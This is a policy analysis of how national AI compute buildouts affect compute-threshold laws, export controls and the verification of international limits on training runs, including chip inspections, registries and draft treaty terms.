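South Korea has the people and is now buying the compute. In October 2026 the government announced a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). The budget includes 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data, about 13 times what the government spent on data in the tournament's first round. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said the companies in the tournament had told the ministry competing at the frontier would take this kind of pooled effort.

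The two sums add up to the whole budget, so the companies, which must match the state's investment, will presumably pay the staff. The tournament will continue at the same time, and the two programmes could compete for the same engineers. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University has also warned against paying twice for datasets, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

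The new programme comes close to the sceptics' hypothetical. Ten thousand Rubins are about 67,000 H100-equivalents, and the ministry may choose the lead developer as early as February, according to Reuters' *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. Running for a year at a third of peak speed, the chips could deliver about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer split its compute as Z.ai or MiniMax did, it would use between 9 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP for final runs. Both figures are above today's frontier-scale threshold. But the programme starts in March 2027, and at the current growth rate the threshold would exceed both figures before the programme's first year ended. Korea's experienced engineers would then probably be short of compute again, although they may still be able to meet the government's stated goal of competing with the leading Chinese open models.

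## What happens to compute-based rules when more states can train?

Rules that regulate AI by computing power could probably still work if a few more states trained large models, because nearly all the chips would still come from the same few suppliers. The bigger problem is that the rules fit the newcomers poorly. The Swiss, Korean and Emirati models with published compute figures all fall below the legal thresholds, and New York's law doesn't cover governments.

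### Why regulators chose compute

Compute governance means governments using chips and computing power to observe, regulate or restrict AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for it, which is that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models and send them across the world, while chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and install. Regulators also can't rely on policing the use of finished models, because a copy needs little hardware to run and a thief can run one in secret.

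Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. They rate compute "high" on all four properties, and they rate data, algorithms and skilled people below "high" on at least two each.

Training a large model is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power. National buildouts don't make detection much harder, since governments publish exact chip counts more often than companies do. But a regulator who knows where the chips are still knows little about how they are being used, because most AI developers rent chips remotely. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should check their customers and report very large jobs. In 2024 this would mainly have involved Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which ran most of the data centres outside China suitable for large training runs. Every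 new national operator would have to report too, under a different country's law.

Compute is excludable because a supplier can refuse to deliver chips, and national buildouts change this property the most. Once JUPITER's chips were in Germany, European public bodies could decide who used them. But the supplier still controls future deliveries, and a state that wants to stay close to the frontier has to keep buying chips.

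Training compute can be estimated the same way in any country, but the estimates are rough. For South Korea's A.X K1, the hardware-based estimate was 40 to 55 percent higher than the token-based one. A difference of that size doesn't matter for a model far below a threshold, but it could change the legal status of a model close to it.

National buildouts barely change the concentrated AI supply chain, because governments rarely make the chips they buy. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2020 Taiwan's TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre level and below. According to Belfield, each controlled item in nuclear technology has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A state that designed its own accelerator would depend less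 on Nvidia but would probably still need TSMC and ASML.

Belfield's version of the argument also assumes that only five to ten companies can train at the frontier. If Japan's FRONTia, South Korea's new programme, Saudi Arabia's Humain and five European gigafactories all went ahead, they would add about eight potential developers. A regulator could track 18 developers as easily as ten, but getting half a dozen governments to apply similar rules to them would be much harder.

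### The thresholds now in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or limit applies. Lawmakers would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers can calculate compute before training and often discover those abilities only afterward.

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest of the main thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then meet extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, unless it persuades the European Commission that the presumption is wrong. South Korea's AI Basic Act uses 10^26 FLOP, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. California and New York use the same threshold. Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* (2026) summarises California's law, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)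 reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026.

| Law | Threshold in FLOP | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | General-purpose model rules have applied since August 2025 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | One part of the definition of "high-performance AI" | In force since 22 January 2026 |
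| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Risk frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, with more duties for large companies | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The United States has no federal equivalent. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order, which used compute thresholds for reporting. That December he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed a three-year freeze on state laws on how developers build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their draft would instead make large developers hire independent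 auditors every six months.

### Which national projects could cross them

Switzerland's Apertus came closest to the EU threshold among completed state-backed models, using about two-thirds of that amount of compute. South Korea's A.X K1 used a fifth and its Motif 3 a tenth. Apertus reached 7 percent of the 10^26 thresholds, and the Korean models reached 1 or 2 percent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also places France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere, leading private developers in middle powers, below the frontier by estimated compute.

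The hardware could do much more. The next table shows how long each machine would take to reach each threshold if one training run used all the machine's chips at a third of peak speed.

| System | Status | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | Running | 65 | 650 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | Running | 57 | 570 |
| Alps, Switzerland | Running | 33 | 330 |
| JUPITER, Germany | Running | 15 | 150 |
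| South Korea's 10,000 Rubins | Planned for 2027 | 5 | 52 |
| One EU gigafactory | Planned | 4 or fewer | 35 or fewer |
| FRONTia, Japan | Planned for 2028 | 2 | 19 |

All four running machines could therefore cross the EU threshold in about two months or less if their operators did not divide them among many users. EUROPA, the consortium that won the EU's frontier competition, may get up to 10^25 FLOP, so it could end up almost exactly at the threshold. Only the planned systems could reach 10^26 FLOP within 100 days. South Korea's new programme might use about 10^26 FLOP on final runs in its first year, so the first Korean model to cross the country's own threshold could be government-funded.

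A model can be powerful even if its training compute is far below these thresholds. Motif 3 probably comes close to the best models of a year earlier, with a hundredth of the compute set by the American thresholds. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises policymakers for assuming that because compute limits frontier research, it also measures the risk that someone will turn a model into a weapon. The protein-prediction model AlphaFold needed only a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute rules will miss small specialised models, which can be dangerous. They defend compute only as a rough indicator of risk for large general-purpose models.

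Adapting an open-weight model also avoids New York's threshold. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But it defines a "frontier developer" as one that has itself used, or plans to use, that much compute. Under that definition, the law would not cover a company that used 10^23 FLOP to improve a free Chinese model, however large the original training run was.

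Legislators also have to decide whether thresholds should rise over time. Belfield wants them to, so that they catch only a few leading systems. If a threshold of 10^26 had risen fourfold a year since September 2024, when he wrote, it would stand at about 2 × 10^28 when FRONTia is due to open. That is more than 30 times what FRONTia could deliver in 100 days, so no planned national machine would come close. A rising threshold makes sense for new risks, which should appear first at the frontier. But for a fixed danger, such as help with making a pathogen, there is no good reason to exempt a model because others have become larger.

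### Export controls as leverage

American export controls reach more national clusters than any of the laws above, because so many of those clusters use Nvidia or AMD chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to use this reach. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes its three tiers: eighteen close allies could buy chips more or less freely, most of the world faced national caps, and about 25 countries under American arms embargoes were effectively shut out.

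Small buyers had an exemption of 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). At about 15,800 units per H100:

26,900,000 / 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s

In 100 days, 1,700 H100s could deliver almost 5 × 10^24 FLOP at a third of peak speed, more than twice the compute used for A.X K1. The rule would therefore have allowed national models of the present size but restricted the next size up.

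The US government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, along with its control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. Egan thinks the rule still showed other countries that Washington was willing and able to control their access.

The remote-access rule that replaced it mainly targets Chinese customers but also affects countries that want to design their own chips. According to Holland & Knight, a factory making certain advanced chips now needs a licence unless the designer is on an American approved list or based in a favoured country. Israeli designers don't automatically qualify. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

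None of those conditions requires a buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which only states that an international agency had certified as regulating frontier AI could import the best chips. This would give governments a strong reason to adopt safety rules. But buyers would have to believe that Washington would keep supplying certified states, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models gave them reason to doubt it.

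Chinese chips could weaken this leverage. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A government that already expected to lose access to American chips would have little reason to heed that warning.

Huawei's lower efficiency wouldn't stop such a government. A cluster as efficient as Huawei's Horinger campus would need about 73 megawatts to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, compared with 30 for one as efficient as xAI's Colossus 2. Many states could supply that much power. Chip supply is the more serious limit for now, because Chinese developers are short of chips themselves. But Egan notes that a Chinese state fund is putting close to $100 billion into the country's semiconductor industry. If China began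 exporting chips in large numbers, rules attached to chip sales would work only if the United States and China both enforced them.

If the United States loosened its controls, more states could build large clusters, but they would keep depending on American suppliers for replacements and repairs, which would give Washington leverage over them. Egan argues that the United States should therefore promote its technology abroad, because strict controls push even close allies to look for alternatives. Each use of the leverage gives buyers another reason to find other suppliers, so it is probably worth saving for serious dangers.

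### Would more trainers make AI more or less dangerous?

Those who want few developers worry first about accidents and theft. Once a model's weights are stolen, nobody can reliably recover them or find every copy. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. A public research centre with hundreds of outside users would find it at least as hard to meet.

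The risk grows with the number of developers. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of losing its best model in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be:

1 − 0.98^8 ≈ 15 percent with eight developers

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28 percent with sixteen

The 2 percent is only an illustration. Theft from a national project becomes a serious worry once the project has a model clearly better than the best open one. Switzerland and the four Korean teams published their models, so there was nothing to steal, and better Chinese models are also free to download.

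Frazier mainly fears a race between states. He distinguishes weak AI sovereignty, in which trusted allies supply some of the inputs, from strong sovereignty, in which all of them are domestic. He argues that as more states pursue strong sovereignty, more of the money goes to military uses, secrecy replaces open research, and each state's precautions then look threatening to the others. He also expects this to crowd out open-source projects, though the Korean and Swiss releases so far don't support this prediction.

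Most national clusters run on American chips and so give states only weak sovereignty. Frazier's argument therefore applies more to the next stage than to the present one. A state two years behind the leaders also gives them little reason to hurry, since they are already competing with one another. But the danger would be greater if two rival neighbours were both close to the frontier, or if a state cut safety work to catch up.

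Others worry more about who holds power if only a few companies in two countries can train the best models. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power as a risk of compute governance itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) collects similar objections, including that established AI companies could capture the regulator, that an oppressive government could misuse a register of chips, and that the rules amount to "AI protectionism". Countries without suitable data centres, which one group of researchers calls the "Compute Desert", have few prospects of influencing AI through compute. Sastry and colleagues list spreading AI development across more countries as one possible use of compute policy, though they disagree among themselves about which uses are desirable.

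National clusters would reduce this concentration only where the host state controls what runs on them. A state with its own developer might also take more interest in international rules, because it would have something to regulate and something to offer. The little evidence available is mixed. Frazier recalls that France used its AI summit in February 2025 to promote Mistral, while President Macron courted investors with promises to simplify EU regulation. Having a national champion can make a government want more influence over the rules but also prefer weaker ones.

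### Do governments apply the rules to their own projects?

Public operators should be easier to regulate than companies, since they answer to ministers and publish a lot about their machines. But the government regulating them may also be paying for the model and want it to succeed.

New York's law exempts much of the public sector. It defines a "person" as an individual, company or other nongovernmental body, so a government agency that trained a frontier model would not be a frontier developer. Universities in the state are exempt for academic research. Empire AI, the state-backed consortium that runs a shared computing centre for universities, is exempt without that limit. These exemptions probably have little effect today, because a university cluster is unlikely to train a model with 10^26 FLOP soon, but legislators rarely remember to remove an exemption when circumstances change.

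State-backed start-ups would get lighter treatment too. New York's fines and heavier duties, including a published plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. An earlier version of the law used compute to define these large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company like Motif could train a model above the compute threshold and owe some reports, but would face no fine under the law for failing to file them.

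The EU's AI Act is stricter on paper because its definition of a provider includes public authorities. But it excludes systems used only for defence or national security, which are among the main reasons governments give for building their own compute. The larger problem in the EU is a conflict of interest, because the European Commission chose EUROPA as the winner of its competition and would also enforce the Act's systemic-risk duties if EUROPA's model crossed 10^25 FLOP. South Korea's science ministry likewise runs the national tournament and leads the work on the AI Basic Act. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which would cover the companies behind FRONTia, has no fines for private firms, so officials would have to rely on guidance, requests for information and publicity.

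Governments could set safety conditions without new laws by attaching them to the money and chips they hand out, but they don't seem to have made this a priority. The marking scheme for South Korea's second round covered benchmarks, industrial plans and users' opinions. It had no separate marks for safety, although the government agency's own tests may have covered it. Safety isn't among the criteria in the EuroHPC call for scientific AI projects either. Governments could require recipients to test their models for dangerous abilities and protect the weights, which would cost little compared with the computing time, and could enforce this by withholding the next allocation.

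## Could a limit on training be verified with many national clusters?

Inspectors could probably check a limit on very large training runs even if a dozen more governments owned big AI clusters, because large clusters are hard to hide. Checking what the chips are doing is harder, and engineers have not yet built or tested much of the equipment for it. A limit low enough to cover models like Switzerland's Apertus might be unenforceable, because inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

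### What an agreement could limit

Verification means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement rather than taking its word for it. An agreement could limit the size of a training run in FLOP, the size of a cluster that may operate without inspection, or the kind of work the chips do. It could allow inference on existing models but forbid new training, or require tests for dangerous abilities before a model's wide release.

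The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from MIRI, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to stop anyone from building AI that is much more capable than people at all mental tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be at a site open to inspectors.

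The ban would rule out most of the state-backed models trained so far. Apertus, Falcon 180B and both of SK Telecom's models exceeded 10^24 FLOP in pretraining, while Motif 3 and Solar Open 2 used slightly less. Adapting an existing model would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek probably used for R1-Zero.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), covers many more kinds of rule but only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips in use for months. According to the paper, a verifier has to confirm that owners report their chips' work truthfully, that the known data centres do no unreported work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Finding hidden chips is the hardest part, since a state can cooperate fully at every declared site while training a model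 elsewhere.

### Shavit's scheme of 2023

Many of these ideas go back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which sets out a scheme with three parts:

- **On the chip:** the chip's built-in software pauses it at random moments and saves a copy of the model parameters in its memory, along with a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that copy.
- **At the data centre:** the developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors check that this recipe would have produced the saved parameters. They would work mainly with hashes, so that the developer can keep its model and data secret.
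- **In the supply chain:** inspectors track who owns each chip, so that they can choose chips to examine at random.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run, so they can examine a small sample. Suppose each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, and the inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a run within a month of its end. Shavit's formula then simplifies to:

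chip inspections a year ≈ 2.4 × (FLOP the chips could perform in a year at peak speed ÷ limit)

Germany's JUPITER supercomputer could perform about 7.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at peak speed. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to examine about 180 of its 23,536 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of at least twice the limit. The 90 percent applies only to runs that large because copies of the model saved before a run passes the limit don't show a violation.

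The next table applies the formula to the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, using Shavit's assumption that one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year.

| Limit on a training run | Chip inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 million | 1,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 150,000 | 150 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15,000 | 15 |

For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the world's civilian nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Verifying a limit of 10^25 FLOP or more would therefore take a manageable number of people, but a limit of 10^24 would take several times the IAEA's staff. The work also grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips, so a fixed limit would take more effort to verify every year.

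The scheme's main weakness is that it needs chips with suitable built-in software. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and their owners may not be able to add them. A state can also defeat the electronic protections on chips it holds, so Shavit relies on physical inspection to find signs of tampering.

### How ready the methods are

Several methods could start as soon as governments agreed to them, but these mostly help find chips or depend on people talking.

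| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns which chips, and where | Possible now, using sales records |
| Inspection of declared sites | That the listed chips are there and intact | Possible now, with precedents in arms control |
| Satellite images and power use | Where large sites are | In use now, but only as a supplement |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any kind of violation | Possible now, with uncertain results |
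| Features built into chips | Where a chip is and what it has run | Two to five years of development to resist a competent state |
| Network taps and power meters inside data centres | Whether reported work matches actual work | Needs development and testing |
| Rerunning parts of a recorded training run | Whether the records are genuine | Unsolved research problems |

Verification would naturally start with a registry of chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, states would have 120 days to list the location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of the chips in every covered cluster. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Domestic authorities could check the list against the sales records of chip makers and server builders, and foreign inspectors could spot-check it. For new chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI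 Development* (2025) suggests tracking each component through the supply chain and putting inspectors and cameras in chip factories. But chip makers have already sold millions of accelerators, and a state could hide enough of them for a large training run.

Power use is a good clue only for finding the largest sites. At the efficiency of xAI's Colossus 2, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 86 megawatts, one with 10,000 needs 9, and one with 1,000 needs less than 1. Scher and colleagues think that sites above 100,000 are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those of around 10,000. They are unsure about finding sites of around 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those below 100. As chips become more efficient, a site with the same computing power becomes easier to hide.

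Power meters could help to account for all the computing in a known data centre. If the readings implied that the chips had performed 10^26 FLOP in a quarter and the owner's records accounted for only 6 × 10^25, the owner would have to explain the rest. The estimate would be rough, though, because the same chips can do very different amounts of useful work, as SK Telecom's engineers found. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best possible efficiency and expected power draw among the unsolved problems.

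Pretraining should be easier to distinguish from inference than reinforcement learning is. Pretraining sends much more traffic between servers than inference does, and a network tap, a device that reads the data passing between chips, should detect the difference. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so identifying it would require checking the tapped traffic against the owner's description of the work. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some taps to existing machines, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips.

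Checking the training records is the least developed step. Inspectors would have to rerun selected pieces of a training run on a cluster that both sides trust, because repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, and small hardware differences would keep the results from matching exactly. Nobody has shown that rerunning pieces would catch a state that had prepared false data and code to deceive inspectors.

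Until technical verification methods work, MIRI's draft treaty would keep inspectors at the sites. Scher and colleagues accept an earlier estimate that it would take two to five years to make built-in chip features hard for a competent state to defeat. Owners would then need more time to install new chips or modify old ones.

### How many sites would inspectors have to cover?

No complete list of data centres exists, but the number of chips sets an upper limit on the number of large sites. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026 with only 86 sites. If the same share applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 11.2 million would be elsewhere. These could fill at most 1,120 sites of 10,000 each:

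86 + 11,200,000 / 10,000 ≈ 1,200 sites

The next table repeats the calculation for three thresholds and adds the public machines. The last column shows the largest training run that a site just below the threshold could finish in 100 days at a third of peak speed.

| Sites above this many H100-equivalents | Most possible worldwide | Public machines running now | Public sites planned | Run possible just below the threshold |
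|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11,300 | 9 (80,000 H100-equivalents) | 8 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 4 (55,000) | 7 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0 | 6 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |

The nine running machines are JUPITER, Alps, Isambard-AI, ABCI 3.0, MareNostrum 5, Leonardo, LUMI, America's Lux and Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, assuming the cloud is at one site. The planned ones are HammerHAI in Stuttgart, South Korea's cluster of 10,000 Rubins, Japan's FRONTia and five EU gigafactories. The table leaves out India's pool, Saudi Arabia's Humain and South Korea's 50,000 Blackwells because their chips may end up spread over several sites. The true worldwide numbers are probably well below the maximum, since many chips are in sites much larger or smaller than these thresholds.

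National clusters would add little to what a verifier would have to count. The nine public machines have about 0.4 percent of the chips sold, and even the planned ones would add only a handful of sites to a list of hundreds or thousands.

A threshold of 100,000 would be the easiest to verify, but it would exempt every public machine now running. A site just below the threshold could finish a training run more than half the size of Grok 4's. With a threshold of 10,000, inspectors would have up to 1,200 sites to cover, compared with the more than 700 nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors. With a threshold of 1,000, there could be over 11,000 sites, and it is unclear whether anyone could find them all.

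The right size threshold for covering sites depends on the limit for training runs. A site with just under 10,000 H100-equivalents would need almost a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, so covering larger sites would be a reasonable way to verify a limit at that level. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would require covering sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents to give the same assurance. MIRI's threshold is 16 H100-equivalents because its limit is much lower, but a hidden cluster of that size could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about two years.

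### What more owners change

Public machines suit inspectors because they are large and stay in one place, and because sales records from Nvidia and AMD could confirm most of the chip counts that operators publish. A university machine with hundreds of outside users would also be a poor place for a secret training run, because more people could notice it and report it. A defence ministry's cluster has none of these advantages except perhaps the sales records.

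Public machines also run scientific work, which complicates verification. Shavit saw no simple way for a chip's software to tell climate models and other simulations from AI, so he would exempt some chips at first. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues ask states to avoid putting AI chips alongside other computers in declared sites, although they accept that this may not be worth the trouble.

More owners also make it easier to split a run. Suppose ten machines like JUPITER, in ten countries, shared one forbidden run equally, and inspectors examined 180 chips a year at only one of them. By Shavit's formula, the chance of catching the run would fall from 90 percent to about 20 percent. If inspectors examined 180 chips at each of the ten, the chance would return to 90 percent. Shavit therefore suggests treating the world's chips as if they had one owner, which works only if nearly every country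 with a large cluster takes part.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the computing power. In October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters and China had 231,000, compared with 79,000 in the rest of the G7, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Public data are too incomplete for a verifier to rely on. Pilz and colleagues, for example, leave out the names of Chinese clusters and round the figures to protect their sources. But both governments' intelligence services presumably know more.

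Other countries matter to a limit on training because they could overtake the countries that stopped. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China halted, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. National clusters would probably shorten that time. They would also give more governments a reason to ask for something in return for joining the limit.

Governments that want to depend less on Washington and Beijing would find MIRI's terms hard to accept. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, including small academic ones. A state that left the agreement would have to give up or destroy its covered clusters. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway, either to gain access to AI infrastructure and security or under pressure from sanctions.

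Belfield proposes giving other countries a larger role through an international agency that would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, which includes those of Japan, South Korea, France and Canada. The agency would start with joint tests of models and only later try out data-centre audits. He thinks building such institutions could take decades, but a government that helped write the rules might be more willing to let inspectors in.

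### When small sites work together

Low-communication training between distant sites weakens any rule based on the size of a single site. To address this, MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work together on the same task. It also limits a cluster's total memory, which affects what a small group of chips can contribute. States would have to move chips out of many small sites if inspectors couldn't cover them all.

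These definitions close a legal loophole, but inspectors still have to discover that scattered chips are working together. A chip registry is probably the better defence, because a large run needs many chips wherever they are, and inspectors can notice if thousands go missing from the sales chain. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes violations harder to detect. The ban might cover open research on long-distance training, including methods that some governments hope to use to pool their machines.

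### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Shavit based his proposal on nuclear safeguards. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, depending on how the centrifuges are arranged and how long they run. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the IAEA has let states use the equipment while it checks what they make. The AI equivalent would let states use chips for permitted work. By Shavit's count, nine states have nuclear weapons and 33 benefit from nuclear power.

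Nuclear agreements also offer precedents for difficult cases. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. Governments could likewise start by limiting only very large training runs, then lower the threshold as inspections improve.

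The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weakest after a violation, because inspectors can weigh and seal enriched uranium but can't find every copy of a model. Verification therefore has to detect a prohibited training run before it finishes, or at least before anyone copies the weights off site.

The amount of hardware needed for a dangerous model also keeps falling. Scher and colleagues assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year. If inspectors had to cover sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents today, they would have to cover those above about 1,100 in two years to keep the same assurance. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain, the threshold would fall to 100, and sites that small are far harder to find. MIRI proposes also restricting research into better training methods, which would require much more intrusive checks than counting chips. Without such restrictions,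 any limit on FLOP would gradually stop limiting what a model can do.

Arms control also depends on states staying in the agreement. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme under sanctions. A state that left an AI agreement could immediately start a forbidden training run on clusters it was already running, unless the agreement let other members switch off its chips.

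### The talks of late 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but their public statements don't mention limits on training or ways to verify them. China's commerce ministry said in September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

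Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows.

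In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He planned to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi.

In MIRI's outline of how an agreement might develop, the second stage includes secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on data centres, and advance notice of very large training runs. Binding limits and trials of verification come in the next stage. Under the outline, other countries also start to disclose their data centres voluntarily, using the American and Chinese reports as a template. Operators of public supercomputers could disclose theirs without waiting for either government, because they already publish most of the figures.
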